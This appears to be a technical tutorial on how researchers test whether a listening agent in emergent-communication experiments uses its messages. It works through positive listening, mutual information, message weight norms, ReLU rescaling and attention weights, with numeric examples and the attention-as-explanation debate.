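# How to tell what a listening agent takes from a message: inspecting weights, units and messages in learned communication

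## Speakers, listeners and what counts as listening

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks learn to exchange messages with no preset meaning. Researchers give two or more networks, called agents, a shared task and a channel for passing symbols, and reward them when the task goes well. According to Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, some researchers hope to learn how human language may have evolved, and others want networks that solve problems by talking to one another and to people. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) add, in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, that anyone monitoring such agents needs to know why they act as they do, and that the agents' messages might help explain it.

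The messages explain the listener's behaviour only if the listener acts on them, and a good score does not prove that it does. Researchers therefore test this more directly by inspecting the network's weights, measuring the statistical dependence between messages and actions, or swapping one message for another to see whether the listener's behaviour changes.

### A speaker, a listener and a reward

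The agent that sends a message is the speaker and the agent that receives it is the listener. One agent can fill both roles. Each agent has a policy, a function (here a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. One of the speaker's actions is to choose a symbol, which becomes part of the listener's input.

A network takes numbers as input, so the symbol must first be encoded as numbers. This is usually done with a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a single 1. With four symbols, the third becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). If the listener also observes two numbers, 0.7 and −1.2, joining the lists gives (0.7, −1.2, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the policy network takes all six numbers as one input. It might output a probability of 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right. Nothing in the input marks the last four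 entries as a message, and training may teach the network to rely on them or to ignore them.

An agent's input can hold more than one message. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) gave each agent its own last message, the other agent's last message and an observation.

The networks start with random weights and are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the main teaching signal is a reward based on success or failure. Under REINFORCE, the most common training rule in this field, choices that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and choices that led to less become less likely. Nobody tells the speaker which symbol to send or the listener how to respond. When the channel carries discrete symbols, no error signal can pass back through it from one network to the other, so each agent learns about its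 partner only through the reward. Other designs send continuous numbers. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) examines latent messages of this kind, in which one language model passes its internal states to another.

### Games that need messages and games that do not

In the referential game, the speaker has to tell the listener which of several objects is the target. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a version with photographs of 463 everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, the speaker receives two pictures of different things and knows which one is the target. It sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener receives the symbol as a one-hot vector, along with the two pictures in random order, and picks a picture. Both agents get a reward of 1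 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise.

Without the symbol, the listener can do no better than 50 per cent, since nothing else in its input distinguishes the target. Lazaridou and colleagues measured success rates of 99 to 100 per cent, so everything above 50 per cent must have come through the symbol. But the score doesn't show what the symbols convey. One type of speaker reached 99 per cent using only 2 of its 100 available symbols.

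Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed 181 publications in *A Survey on Emergent Language* (2024) and found that referential games were the most common type. Lowe and colleagues call such games non-situated, because the agents only send and interpret signals. In a situated game the agents also move, collect or choose things, and those actions affect the reward directly, so agents can succeed without relying on messages. Peters and colleagues point out that if two agents in a small grid can only go left or right, each can often predict the other's move from past behaviour or a simple rule. Agents can also settle into a convention, much as drivers keep to one side of the road without consulting each other.

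Suppose that two agents in a situated game average a reward of 1.0 when trained without a channel and 1.3 when trained with one. Lowe and colleagues regard such a gain as sufficient evidence of communication, because the agents must be passing information that affects their behaviour. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious about the related test of removing the channel and seeing whether the score drops. A channel adds inputs and weights, and this extra capacity might help a network learn even if the agents never establish communication. The same concern seems to apply to the gain in this example, unless the agents without a channel had networks of the same size.

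The reward cannot show what kind of difference the channel made. The listener may be matching its action to one that the speaker announced, or it may be treating the arrival of any symbol as a cue to act. Comparing training methods is even harder, because the method with the higher score may have produced agents that act better but whose messages are no better. For language models, Zhang and Emu name other possible explanations, including the extra computation that an exchange involves and the reuse of context.

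### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions, one for each end of the channel. Write $\bar m$ for the sequence of messages an agent sends over an episode, $\bar o$ for its observations and $\bar a$ for its actions. The agent shows positive signalling if

$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is statistically dependent on". A speaker that tends to send symbol 1 before going left meets the condition. The listener does not appear in the definition at all, so agents can signal to a partner that ignores them.

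Positive listening concerns the receiving agent's policy $\pi$. The agent shows it if there is some message $m$ from another agent for which

$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0}) - \pi(o,m) \rVert_\tau > 0 .$$

Here $o$ is the listener's observation, $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros replacing the message, and the double bars denote a distance between the courses of action the agent would be expected to follow in the two cases. Cope and Schoots call the zero vector a silence message. They also give a simpler version, which requires only that the policy's output differ between the message and silence.

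Both definitions are loose, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge. Almost any agent with a channel will satisfy them to some degree. An untrained network with random weights would probably pass the listening test, since a message that moves a probability from 0.5000 to 0.5001 produces a distance above zero. It is more useful to measure how much a message changes the agent's behaviour, which most of the diagnostics attempt to do.

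Lowe and colleagues devised this distinction for small agents, but it has since been used for language models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models that exchange numbers in strategic games, applies the standard that structured messages do not establish communication unless the receivers' actions are sensitive to them.

Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that this way of defining listening favours obedience. A person can listen carefully to a suggestion and reject it. An agent that did the same would act as if no message had come, and a test that links messages directly to actions would miss its evaluation of the message. The objection has some force for a single decision but less over many situations, because an agent that weighs messages will presumably follow some of them, and its behaviour will then vary with what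 it receives. But if an agent rejected every message, its actions alone would not distinguish it from one that never read them.

### Whether a message arrives, and which one

Comparing a message with silence tests only whether message presence (that something arrived) affects the listener, not whether message identity (which message arrived) does. The table gives the probability of going left for three invented listeners in the same fixed situation.

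| Listener | Zero vector | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the channel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reacts to presence only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reacts to identity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The middle listener satisfies the 2019 definition of positive listening, even though it responds the same way to either symbol. A network behaves like this if every symbol adds the same amount to its internal sums. The zero vector is a further problem because in many games a symbol arrives every round, so the network never receives a zero vector during training. Its response to one may reflect the unfamiliar input more than any use of messages.

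Cope and Schoots call plain positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and add a stricter version, positive listening with sensitivity $s$. This requires the listener's response to the message it received to differ from its response to at least $s$ other messages. Since they count silence as a message, the middle listener in the table still reaches a sensitivity of 1. The bottom listener reaches 2, which is possible only if at least two genuine symbols produce different responses.

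The same separation works for scores. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, let $Y(x,z)$ equal 1 if the receiver answers example $x$ correctly when it gets message $z$, and 0 otherwise. With $z(x)$ for the message that belongs to $x$, $z(x')$ for a message made for a different example, $\varnothing$ for no message and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over examples, their two contrasts are

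$$\Delta_{\text{presence}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(x,z(x)) - Y(x,\varnothing)\,],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(x,z(x)) - Y(x,z(x'))\,].$$

If a listener answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the right messages, 60 with none and 78 with messages made for other questions, the presence contrast is 20 percentage points and the content contrast is 2. Nearly all of the gain remains when the messages are about something else. Both contrasts measure correct answers, whereas positive listening includes any change in behaviour caused by a message, even one that doesn't make the listener more successful.

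### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the diagnostics put a number on dependence, and they need two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\ln p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A speaker that always sends the same symbol has an entropy of 0, and one that sends two symbols equally often has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats.

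Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a message $M$ and an action $A$,

$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\ln \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)} .$$

The fraction compares how often a message and an action occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

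Suppose an agent sends symbols 1 and 2 equally often and goes left and right equally often. Symbol 1 accompanies left in 40 per cent of rounds and right in 10 per cent, and symbol 2 does the reverse. Two terms of the sum are $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.25)$ and two are $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.25)$, which add up to about 0.193 nats. The uncertainty about the action falls from 0.693 nats to 0.500 once the symbol is known. Swapping $M$ and $A$ in the formula gives the same value, so we cannot tell from it whether the message influenced the action or something else caused both.

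### The matrix communication game

The running example is a situated game that Lowe and colleagues chose because it is about the simplest one in which agents both talk and act. In a matrix game, two agents each pick an action, and the pair of actions determines which cell of each agent's payoff table gives its reward. Lowe and colleagues added a channel that agents can use without losing any reward. A round runs as follows.

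1. Both agents see both payoff tables.
2. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol as a one-hot vector.
3. The other agent sees that symbol and sends one of its own.
4. Both agents, now with both symbols in view, act at the same moment and collect their rewards.

Lowe and colleagues drew new payoff tables for each round, taking every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so most payoffs lie between about −3.5 and 3.5. They did this to keep each agent uncertain about what the other would do. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. The game comes in three sizes, each with slightly more symbols than actions.

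| Table size | Payoffs in view | Symbols | Highest possible message entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 8 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 4×4 | 32 | 6 | 1.792 |
| 8×8 | 128 | 10 | 2.303 |

Here is one invented draw for the smallest size. Each cell gives agent 1's reward and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 2.1, 1.2 | −0.4, −0.9 |
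| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | −1.3, 0.3 | 1.6, 1.9 |

Each agent does best by matching the other's action, but agent 1 gets a higher payoff in the top left cell and agent 2 in the bottom right. An honest symbol for "I am about to take action 2" would be useful here. In other draws, one action gives agent 1 a higher payoff whatever its partner does, and agent 2 can see this from the payoff tables. The agents can therefore anticipate each other from the payoffs or from the messages, and a good reward could come from either.

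Each agent's policy is a network with two layers of hidden units, which hold the intermediate values between input and output. One set of weights computes the action probabilities from the second layer, another computes the message probabilities from the same layer, and the same reward trains both sets.

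## The weights on the message input

A message can affect a listener's behaviour only through the weights that connect the message input to the rest of the network. Researchers can inspect these weights in a trained network without playing any rounds, and Lowe and colleagues recommend doing so as one way to rule out positive listening conclusively. The weights are much less useful for showing that a listener does use its messages.

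### The message input norm

The first layer of the listener's network combines the observation $o$ and the message $m$:

$$h = f(W_o\,o + W_m\,m + b).$$

Here $h$ lists the values of the first hidden units. The matrices $W_o$ and $W_m$ hold the weights on the observation and the message, with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each unit's sum, and the activation function $f$ then transforms each sum separately. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the smallest matrix game, Lowe and colleagues gave the network 40 hidden units, so the weights on the partner's four symbols form a 40 × 4 matrix.

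The message input norm is the size of $W_m$. The usual way to calculate it is to square every weight, add up the squares and take the root:

$$\lVert W_m \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}^2}\,,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from symbol $k$ to hidden unit $j$. If the norm is 0, every weight in $W_m$ is 0, and $W_m m$ is 0 for any message. The hidden values are then $f(W_o o + b)$ whatever the speaker sends. The later layers receive nothing but these values, so the action probabilities cannot depend on the message either.

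The argument also holds for networks with memory if the norm covers every weight matrix that receives the input. Cope and Schoots built their agents from LSTMs, networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next and pass each input through four separate weight matrices. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, used input weights to find which time series help predict others. For an LSTM, they stack the four matrices and rule out an input's influence only if its whole column is zero.

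A norm above zero is only weak evidence that the message affects the agent's actions. In the matrix game, Lowe and colleagues found that the norm of the message weights was similar to that of the payoff weights. Yet when they changed the message and kept the game fixed, the other agent's action probabilities hardly changed. Several features of the first layer and the layers after it can produce this combination.

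### Only differences between columns tell symbols apart

Multiplying $W_m$ by a one-hot message selects one column, so if symbol 2 arrives, $W_m m$ is the second column. The listener can therefore distinguish two symbols only if their columns differ, but the norm of $W_m$ adds up the sizes of all the columns whether or not they differ.

Two invented listeners each have two ReLU units and two symbols. In this situation, the observation and the bias together contribute 1 to each unit, so $W_o o + b = (1, 1)$. Both listeners have the same output layer, which calculates $x = 4(h_1 - h_2)$, and each listener goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

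| | Equal columns | Opposite columns |
|---|---|---|
| Column for symbol 1 | (3, 4) | (0.5, 0) |
| Column for symbol 2 | (3, 4) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Message input norm | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Probability of left, zero vector | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of left, symbol 1 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Probability of left, symbol 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the listener with equal columns, either symbol gives the hidden values (4, 5), so $x = -4$ and the probability of going left is 0.02. For the listener with opposite columns, symbol 1 gives (1.5, 1) and symbol 2 gives (0.5, 1), so $x$ is 2 or −2. The first listener's norm is ten times the second's, but only the second listener's output depends on the symbol.

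The listener with equal columns reacts only to whether a message arrives, yet it meets the 2019 definition of positive listening by a wider margin than the other listener. Replacing the zero vector with a symbol changes its probability of going left by 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the other listener. If a symbol arrives in every round, the listener with equal columns behaves exactly like a network with no channel and a different bias.

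To see this in general, write $w_k$ for the column of symbol $k$, $\bar w$ for the average of all $K$ columns, and split the norm into two parts:

$$\lVert W_m \rVert^2 = K\,\lVert \bar w \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert w_k - \bar w \rVert^2 .$$

When exactly one symbol arrives each round, the listener always adds $\bar w$ to its sums, just as it adds $b$, so only the second part of the formula can depend on which symbol arrived. The two parts are 50 and 0 for equal columns, and 0 and 0.5 for opposite columns.

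Ordinary training pushes the message weights toward equal columns. Suppose the update after a round raises a hidden unit's bias. The gradient for that bias is the same as the gradient for the unit's weight on the symbol that arrived, so the update tends to raise that weight too. Over many rounds, the weight on each symbol in use receives some of the same updates as the bias. The message norm can therefore grow during training even if the messages contain nothing useful.

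### Random starts, unequal inputs and later layers

The message weights start at random, nonzero values. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) describes agents whose starting weights come from a uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is the default in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

In the smallest matrix game, an agent about to act has 16 inputs: eight payoffs, four entries for its own symbol and four for its partner's. Under the same rule, its starting weights would lie between −0.25 and 0.25, with an average square of about 0.021. The 160 weights on the partner's message would have a norm of about 1.83, and the 320 weights on the payoffs a norm of about 2.58, so the two norms would be similar before the agent had learned anything. The training objective that Lowe and colleagues give has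 no penalty on large weights, so nothing in it would shrink the message weights to zero if they turned out to be useless.

Another problem with comparing the message norm to the payoff norm is that the inputs differ in scale. A payoff in this game has a variance of 3, while a one-hot message contains a single 1. Averaged over rounds, the payoffs contribute $3\lVert W_o \rVert^2$ to the squared variation in the hidden units' sums. If the $K$ symbols are equally frequent, switching between them contributes at most $\lVert W_m \rVert^2 / K$. With equal norms and four symbols, the payoffs move the sums at least $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times as much as switching symbols does. In the largest version of the game, with ten symbols, the factor is at least about 5.5. A listener can therefore respond mainly to the payoffs even when the two norms are similar.

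Later layers may also lose a difference that the first layer picks up. For example, if a listener has the columns (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the observation and bias contribute 2 to each unit, the hidden values are (3, 3) after symbol 1 and (1, 1) after symbol 2. The output layer from the earlier example subtracts one unit from the other, so it gets 0 for both symbols and the action probabilities stay the same. A ReLU unit can also block a message if its sum stays below zero whichever symbol arrives. Tank and colleagues make the same point about time series, where zero input weights are sufficient but not necessary for an input to have no influence, since non-zero weights can cancel exactly.

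A message that reaches the hidden layers may still not affect the action. In the network that Lowe and colleagues trained, the same hidden layers produce the action, the agent's own message and an estimate of future reward that makes training more stable. Large weights on the incoming message may therefore affect the estimate or the agent's own message without affecting the action. Tank and colleagues train a separate network for each output because it is hard to tell from a shared network's weights which input influences which output.

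### Rescaling a unit without changing the listener

In a ReLU network, the size of the input weights is partly arbitrary. For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out what follows for a single hidden unit:

1. Multiply all the weights coming into the unit, and its bias, by $\alpha$. The unit's output becomes $\alpha$ times as large.
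2. Divide all the weights going out of the unit by $\alpha$. Every unit in the next layer now receives the same amount as before.

The network still computes the same function. For example, scaling the first unit of the listener with opposite columns by $\alpha = 10$ changes its columns to (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the observation and bias now contribute 10 to that unit. The output layer's weight on the unit falls from 4 to 0.4. After symbol 1, the output layer still calculates $0.4 \times 15 - 4 \times 1 = 2$, and the probability of going left is still 0.88. But the message input norm has risen from 0.71 to 7.07, the same as for the listener that cannot tell the symbols apart.

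With a suitable $\alpha$ for each unit, one can change a listener's norm to any positive value, unless the norm is zero, because multiplying zero weights leaves them at zero. Dividing the message norm by the observation norm doesn't solve the problem. If one unit responds mostly to messages and another mostly to payoffs, rescaling the first changes the ratio but not the behaviour. The ratio within a single unit doesn't change, since $\alpha$ multiplies that unit's message and observation weights alike.

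Training does not settle on one scale by itself. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out that these rescalings can change the norms of individual blocks of weights arbitrarily without changing the training loss. According to *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), rescaling a unit also alters the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights change direction during training. Two listeners that start with identical behaviour can therefore learn differently, and there is no reason to expect them to finish with the same message norm.

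Researchers who prune networks, removing units that contribute little, face a similar problem. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that when units are ranked by the variance of their activity, rescaling can reorder them arbitrarily. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights makes the ranking stable, because the two changes of scale cancel. The same idea helps with message weights. In the example, the first unit's column entries lie 0.5 from their mean and its outgoing weight is 4, which gives a product of 2. After the rescaling, these become 5 and 0.4, and the product is still 2. This corrected measure still misses units that cancel each other and units that stay off because their sum is negative.

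### Making the norm more informative

The simplest correction is to subtract the mean column from each column before calculating the norm. The norm then drops from 7.07 to 0 for the listener with equal columns and stays at 0.71 for the listener with opposite columns. For a third listener, with columns (3.5, 4) and (2.5, 4), it drops from 7.11 to 0.71. This listener's raw norm is almost the same as that of the listener with equal columns, but the corrected norm shows that its two symbols affect the first layer differently.

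The mean should weight each symbol by its frequency. The input for a symbol that never arrives is always 0, so its column receives no gradient and keeps its random starting values. In the referential game where the speaker used only 2 of its 100 symbols, a listener with a separate column for each symbol would have 98 untrained columns that still count towards the raw norm.

Subtracting the mean also works for some messages that are not strictly one-hot. During training, Cope and Schoots drew messages from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which produces blends of symbols whose entries are positive and add up to 1. The listener's first layer then receives a blend of columns that always includes the full mean column. For messages made of arbitrary numbers, whose sum can vary, one would have to measure how much $W_m m$ varies over the messages that arrive.

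Random columns also differ from one another. In the starting network calculated above, subtracting the mean column reduces the norm only from 1.83 to about 1.58. The corrected norm therefore needs a baseline, and the obvious one is its value in the same network before training. If training has barely changed it, there is little sign that the listener learned to separate the symbols.

An increase is harder to interpret, since training moves weights even when there is nothing to learn. Lowe and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small, random gradients can move about as far as one with large, random gradients. They set the learning rate to 0.005 and trained for 250,000 episodes with a batch size of 64. If each update used 64 episodes, there were about 3,900 updates, and independent noise alone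 would move a weight roughly 0.3 from its starting value, which is more than the largest starting weight in the calculation above, 0.25.

A listener trained on scrambled messages provides a better baseline. The researcher keeps the game, network and training algorithm the same but replaces each of the speaker's messages with a random symbol. This listener's message weights are subject to the same drift and pull from the bias, but its messages contain no information about the speaker. If the normal listener's corrected norm is clearly larger over several training runs of each kind, the excess probably comes from something in the real messages. Lowe and colleagues trained agents with scrambled messages, but reported these agents' rewards and the relation between their messages and actions, not the message norm. Comparing the norms would have shown whether communication had anything to do with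 the normal agents' message weights being as large as their payoff weights.

### Message weights over the course of training

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, used message weights as positive evidence of listening. In their game, a flag is placed at random in one of two branches of a forking path on a small two-dimensional grid. The speaker sees the whole map, while the listener sees only one pixel in each direction and has just enough time to explore one branch fully. Both agents get a reward if the listener finds the flag. Without communication, the listener succeeds about 50 per cent of the time.

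The listener first combines the message with what it sees to form a belief, a set of internal numbers from which it predicts its future observations (one can also turn these beliefs into pictures). The part of the network that chooses actions then works from the belief and the current view, without receiving the message directly. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky designed the listener this way because they wanted it to be able to act on a message many steps later, or ignore it, rather than treat messages as mere commands.

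Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky ran each experiment at least three times, for 200,000 episodes each time. They plotted the distribution of the listener's first-layer message weights during training, and it widens at about the time when success rises above 50 per cent. They take this as a sign that the listener has become more sensitive to the channel, and offer it as evidence of positive listening alongside a direct measure of how much messages influence actions.

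The timing fits their interpretation. If the listener had learned nothing from the messages, there would be no particular reason for the weights to spread out just as success improved. Reading the weights is also useful in this setting because it doesn't depend on the listener responding straight away. A message the listener stores and uses ten steps later still has to pass through the first layer.

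But the plot alone cannot support the conclusion. It pools the weights of all units and symbols, so it does not show whether the columns differ. A listener whose two columns are both (4, −4) has widely spread weights but cannot tell its two symbols apart. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky also do not plot the weights on the listener's own observations. Weights throughout the network may well have spread out when the agents began to succeed and the rewards changed. The most important omission is a comparison with a listener trained on scrambled messages, which would show how much the weights spread when the channel carries no information.

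The listener is trained to predict future observations as well as to find the flag. Its message weights might therefore grow because messages help with the predictions, whether or not the part that chooses actions uses the result.

The success rate is stronger evidence than the weight plot in this game because, as in the referential game, a rate reliably above 50 per cent must come from the speaker's messages. The weight plot shows roughly when the listener's first layer changed.

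### Weight inspection elsewhere

Few researchers in emergent communication seem to have taken up the method. Peters and colleagues, in the version of their survey titled *Emergent Language* (2024), describe three measures of positive listening. All three use the probabilities of messages and actions, not the network's weights.

Input weights have had a longer career in research on Granger causality, which asks whether the past of one time series helps to predict another. The problem is much like that of the listener, with a time series in the place of the message. Tank and colleagues do not simply train a network and then inspect it. They add a penalty to the training objective,

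$$\lambda \sum_j \lVert W_{:j} \rVert ,$$

where $W_{:j}$ contains all the weights on series $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to each group of weights as a whole, a suitable training algorithm sets entire groups to exactly zero unless they improve the predictions enough. This makes the zero test useful in practice, since ordinary training almost never produces an exact zero.

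Tank and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from a simple climate model whose true connections they knew. They scored it on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfectly separating real connections from absent ones gets 100. With 1,000 time points and the milder of two levels of chaos, feed-forward networks scored 99.1 and LSTMs 90.0. With 500 time points and stronger chaos, feed-forward networks scored 86.5 and LSTMs 87.5.

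One could apply the same penalty to a listener's message weights, and their norm could then realistically reach exactly zero. But the penalty would change the listener under study, since a strong one could remove a weak but genuine use of messages. Rescaling is also a problem here, because training a ReLU network can reduce a penalty on the first layer by shrinking a unit's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones, without making the listener depend any less on the message.

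Later work on time series raises other objections. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for another way to measure influence when a single network models all the series jointly, because the input weights of such a network do not allow meaningful conclusions about influence. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024) argues that a penalty on the first layer may prevent the network from learning the series properly. The paper replaces the input weights with the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which take every layer into account.

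## Attention weights, gradients and hidden units inside the listener

A listener can have large weights on the message input and still act the same whatever message arrives, because later layers may cancel or block the first layer's output. To trace a message further through the network, researchers examine the attention weights on it, the gradients of the action probabilities with respect to it, and the hidden units' responses to it. These methods cover more of the network than the message input norm does, but all of them can make a message look important when it doesn't affect the listener's actions.

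### Attention over incoming messages

A listener in a larger team receives several messages at once and has to combine them. Attention does this with a weighted average, and the network calculates the weights itself. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, built a design of this kind that later work often uses as a baseline. Each sender $i$ broadcasts two vectors: a key $k_i$, which describes the agents that should listen, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. The listener $j$ produces a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state. The weight on message $i$ and the combined message are then

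$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}\,, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i ,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The first formula is a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The listener's recurrent network receives $c_j$ together with the next observation and chooses an action.

Das and colleagues present attention weights as a way to see which agent is communicating what, and to whom. In one of their games, four agents move across a picture of coloured shapes, each looking for a colour and seeing only a small patch. In the illustrated episode, agent 2 passes over something blue. Agent 4, which has to find blue, starts attending to agent 2 and later reaches the same spot. By the end, all four agents attend mainly to their own messages.

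The picture is plausible, but it shows only $\alpha$, while the listener receives $\alpha$ multiplied by $v$. Suppose two messages, A and B, have scaled scores of 2.2 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The listener goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is ten times the first entry of $c_j$.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.02, −0.01) | (2, 1) |
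| Weight times value | (0.018, −0.009) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Probability of left if zeros replace this value | 0.88 | 0.54 |

With both values in place, the probability of going left is 0.90. Message A has nine times the weight of message B, but B contributes about eleven times as much to the sum. Multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector would correct the ranking here, although the result could still have no effect on later layers.

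Message A's one indirect effect is to take weight away from B. Without A in the softmax, B would have a weight of 1 and the listener would almost certainly go left. The measured effect of a message therefore depends on whether one removes it before or after the network calculates the weights.

A message that nobody sent can receive a high attention weight. In the experiments in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a vector of zeros replaces any absent message. If both the key and the value are zeros, the absent message has a score of 0. If the only real message scores −2.2, the absent one then gets a weight of 0.9.

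Attention weights add up to 1 even when the messages do more harm than good. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) trained agents to find a prey on a 10×10 grid while talking over an unreliable radio channel. Agents with TarMAC's attention took 43.0 steps on average, while agents trained by the same method without messages took 25.0. An attention map of the slower team would still have shown some messages as important.

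### Attention in a newer architecture

Recent designs use attention at more than one point. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) trained one such network to play several games with different numbers of agents.

1. The network gives each pair of agents a score between 0 and 1, calculated from both agents' messages.
2. If the score is at or below a threshold, zeros replace the message. Otherwise the network multiplies the message by its score.
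3. A recurrent network reads the results one after another, and the average of its states becomes the combined message.
4. The combined message serves as the query in a second round of attention, over the objects that the listener itself can see. The keys and values come from the listener's own observation.

In Zhu and colleagues' formula for the last step, the message affects the output only by shifting weight between objects. If the listener sees a single object, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the message, so the message has no influence. Shifting weight between two objects with nearly identical value vectors also changes almost nothing. A high score in the first step therefore doesn't guarantee that the message makes a difference in the last one.

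Removing the threshold slowed learning or lowered the win rate, and in most cases so did raising it to 0.9. These results suggest that selecting messages matters for training, but they don't show which message affected a given action.

Researchers still tend to interpret the weights as influence. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes attention weights as directly affecting how strongly each message influences the recipient's internal state and actions. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, say that the weights define the importance of each value. In their plots, message entries range from about −4 to 4 when the training objective includes a term that rewards messages for predicting future observations, and from about −10 to 10 without it. The scale of what the weights multiply evidently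 depends on training.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's output, mostly in work on text, where the weights apply to words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

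"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with gradients and whether changing the weights changes the output. Neither held consistently. The paper compared weights with gradients using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. In a negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, but the output stayed at 0.01 when that weight was moved to other words, including "was".

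The correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for a simpler network that processes each word separately. A recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours before attention applies, so a weight on one position is partly a weight on the words around it. Similarly, in TarMAC, a sender computes its message from a hidden state that includes earlier messages, so a listener that attends to agent 2 may be receiving information that agent 2 got from agent 3.

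Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. In the original network, the components that calculate the attention weights are trained together with everything else. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components by shuffling the weights at random, or by searching separately for each text for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same answer.

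They then proposed several tests. The simplest is to train the network with equal weights on all words and see whether it does worse. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that such datasets can't be used to settle the question, because the network doesn't need attention for them. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

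Another test transfers the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned and 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a second network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. Its weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simple network scored only 0.700 with this second network's weights. The original weights therefore seem to contain information about which words matter for the task, but a word can be useful for the task without having determined a particular output.

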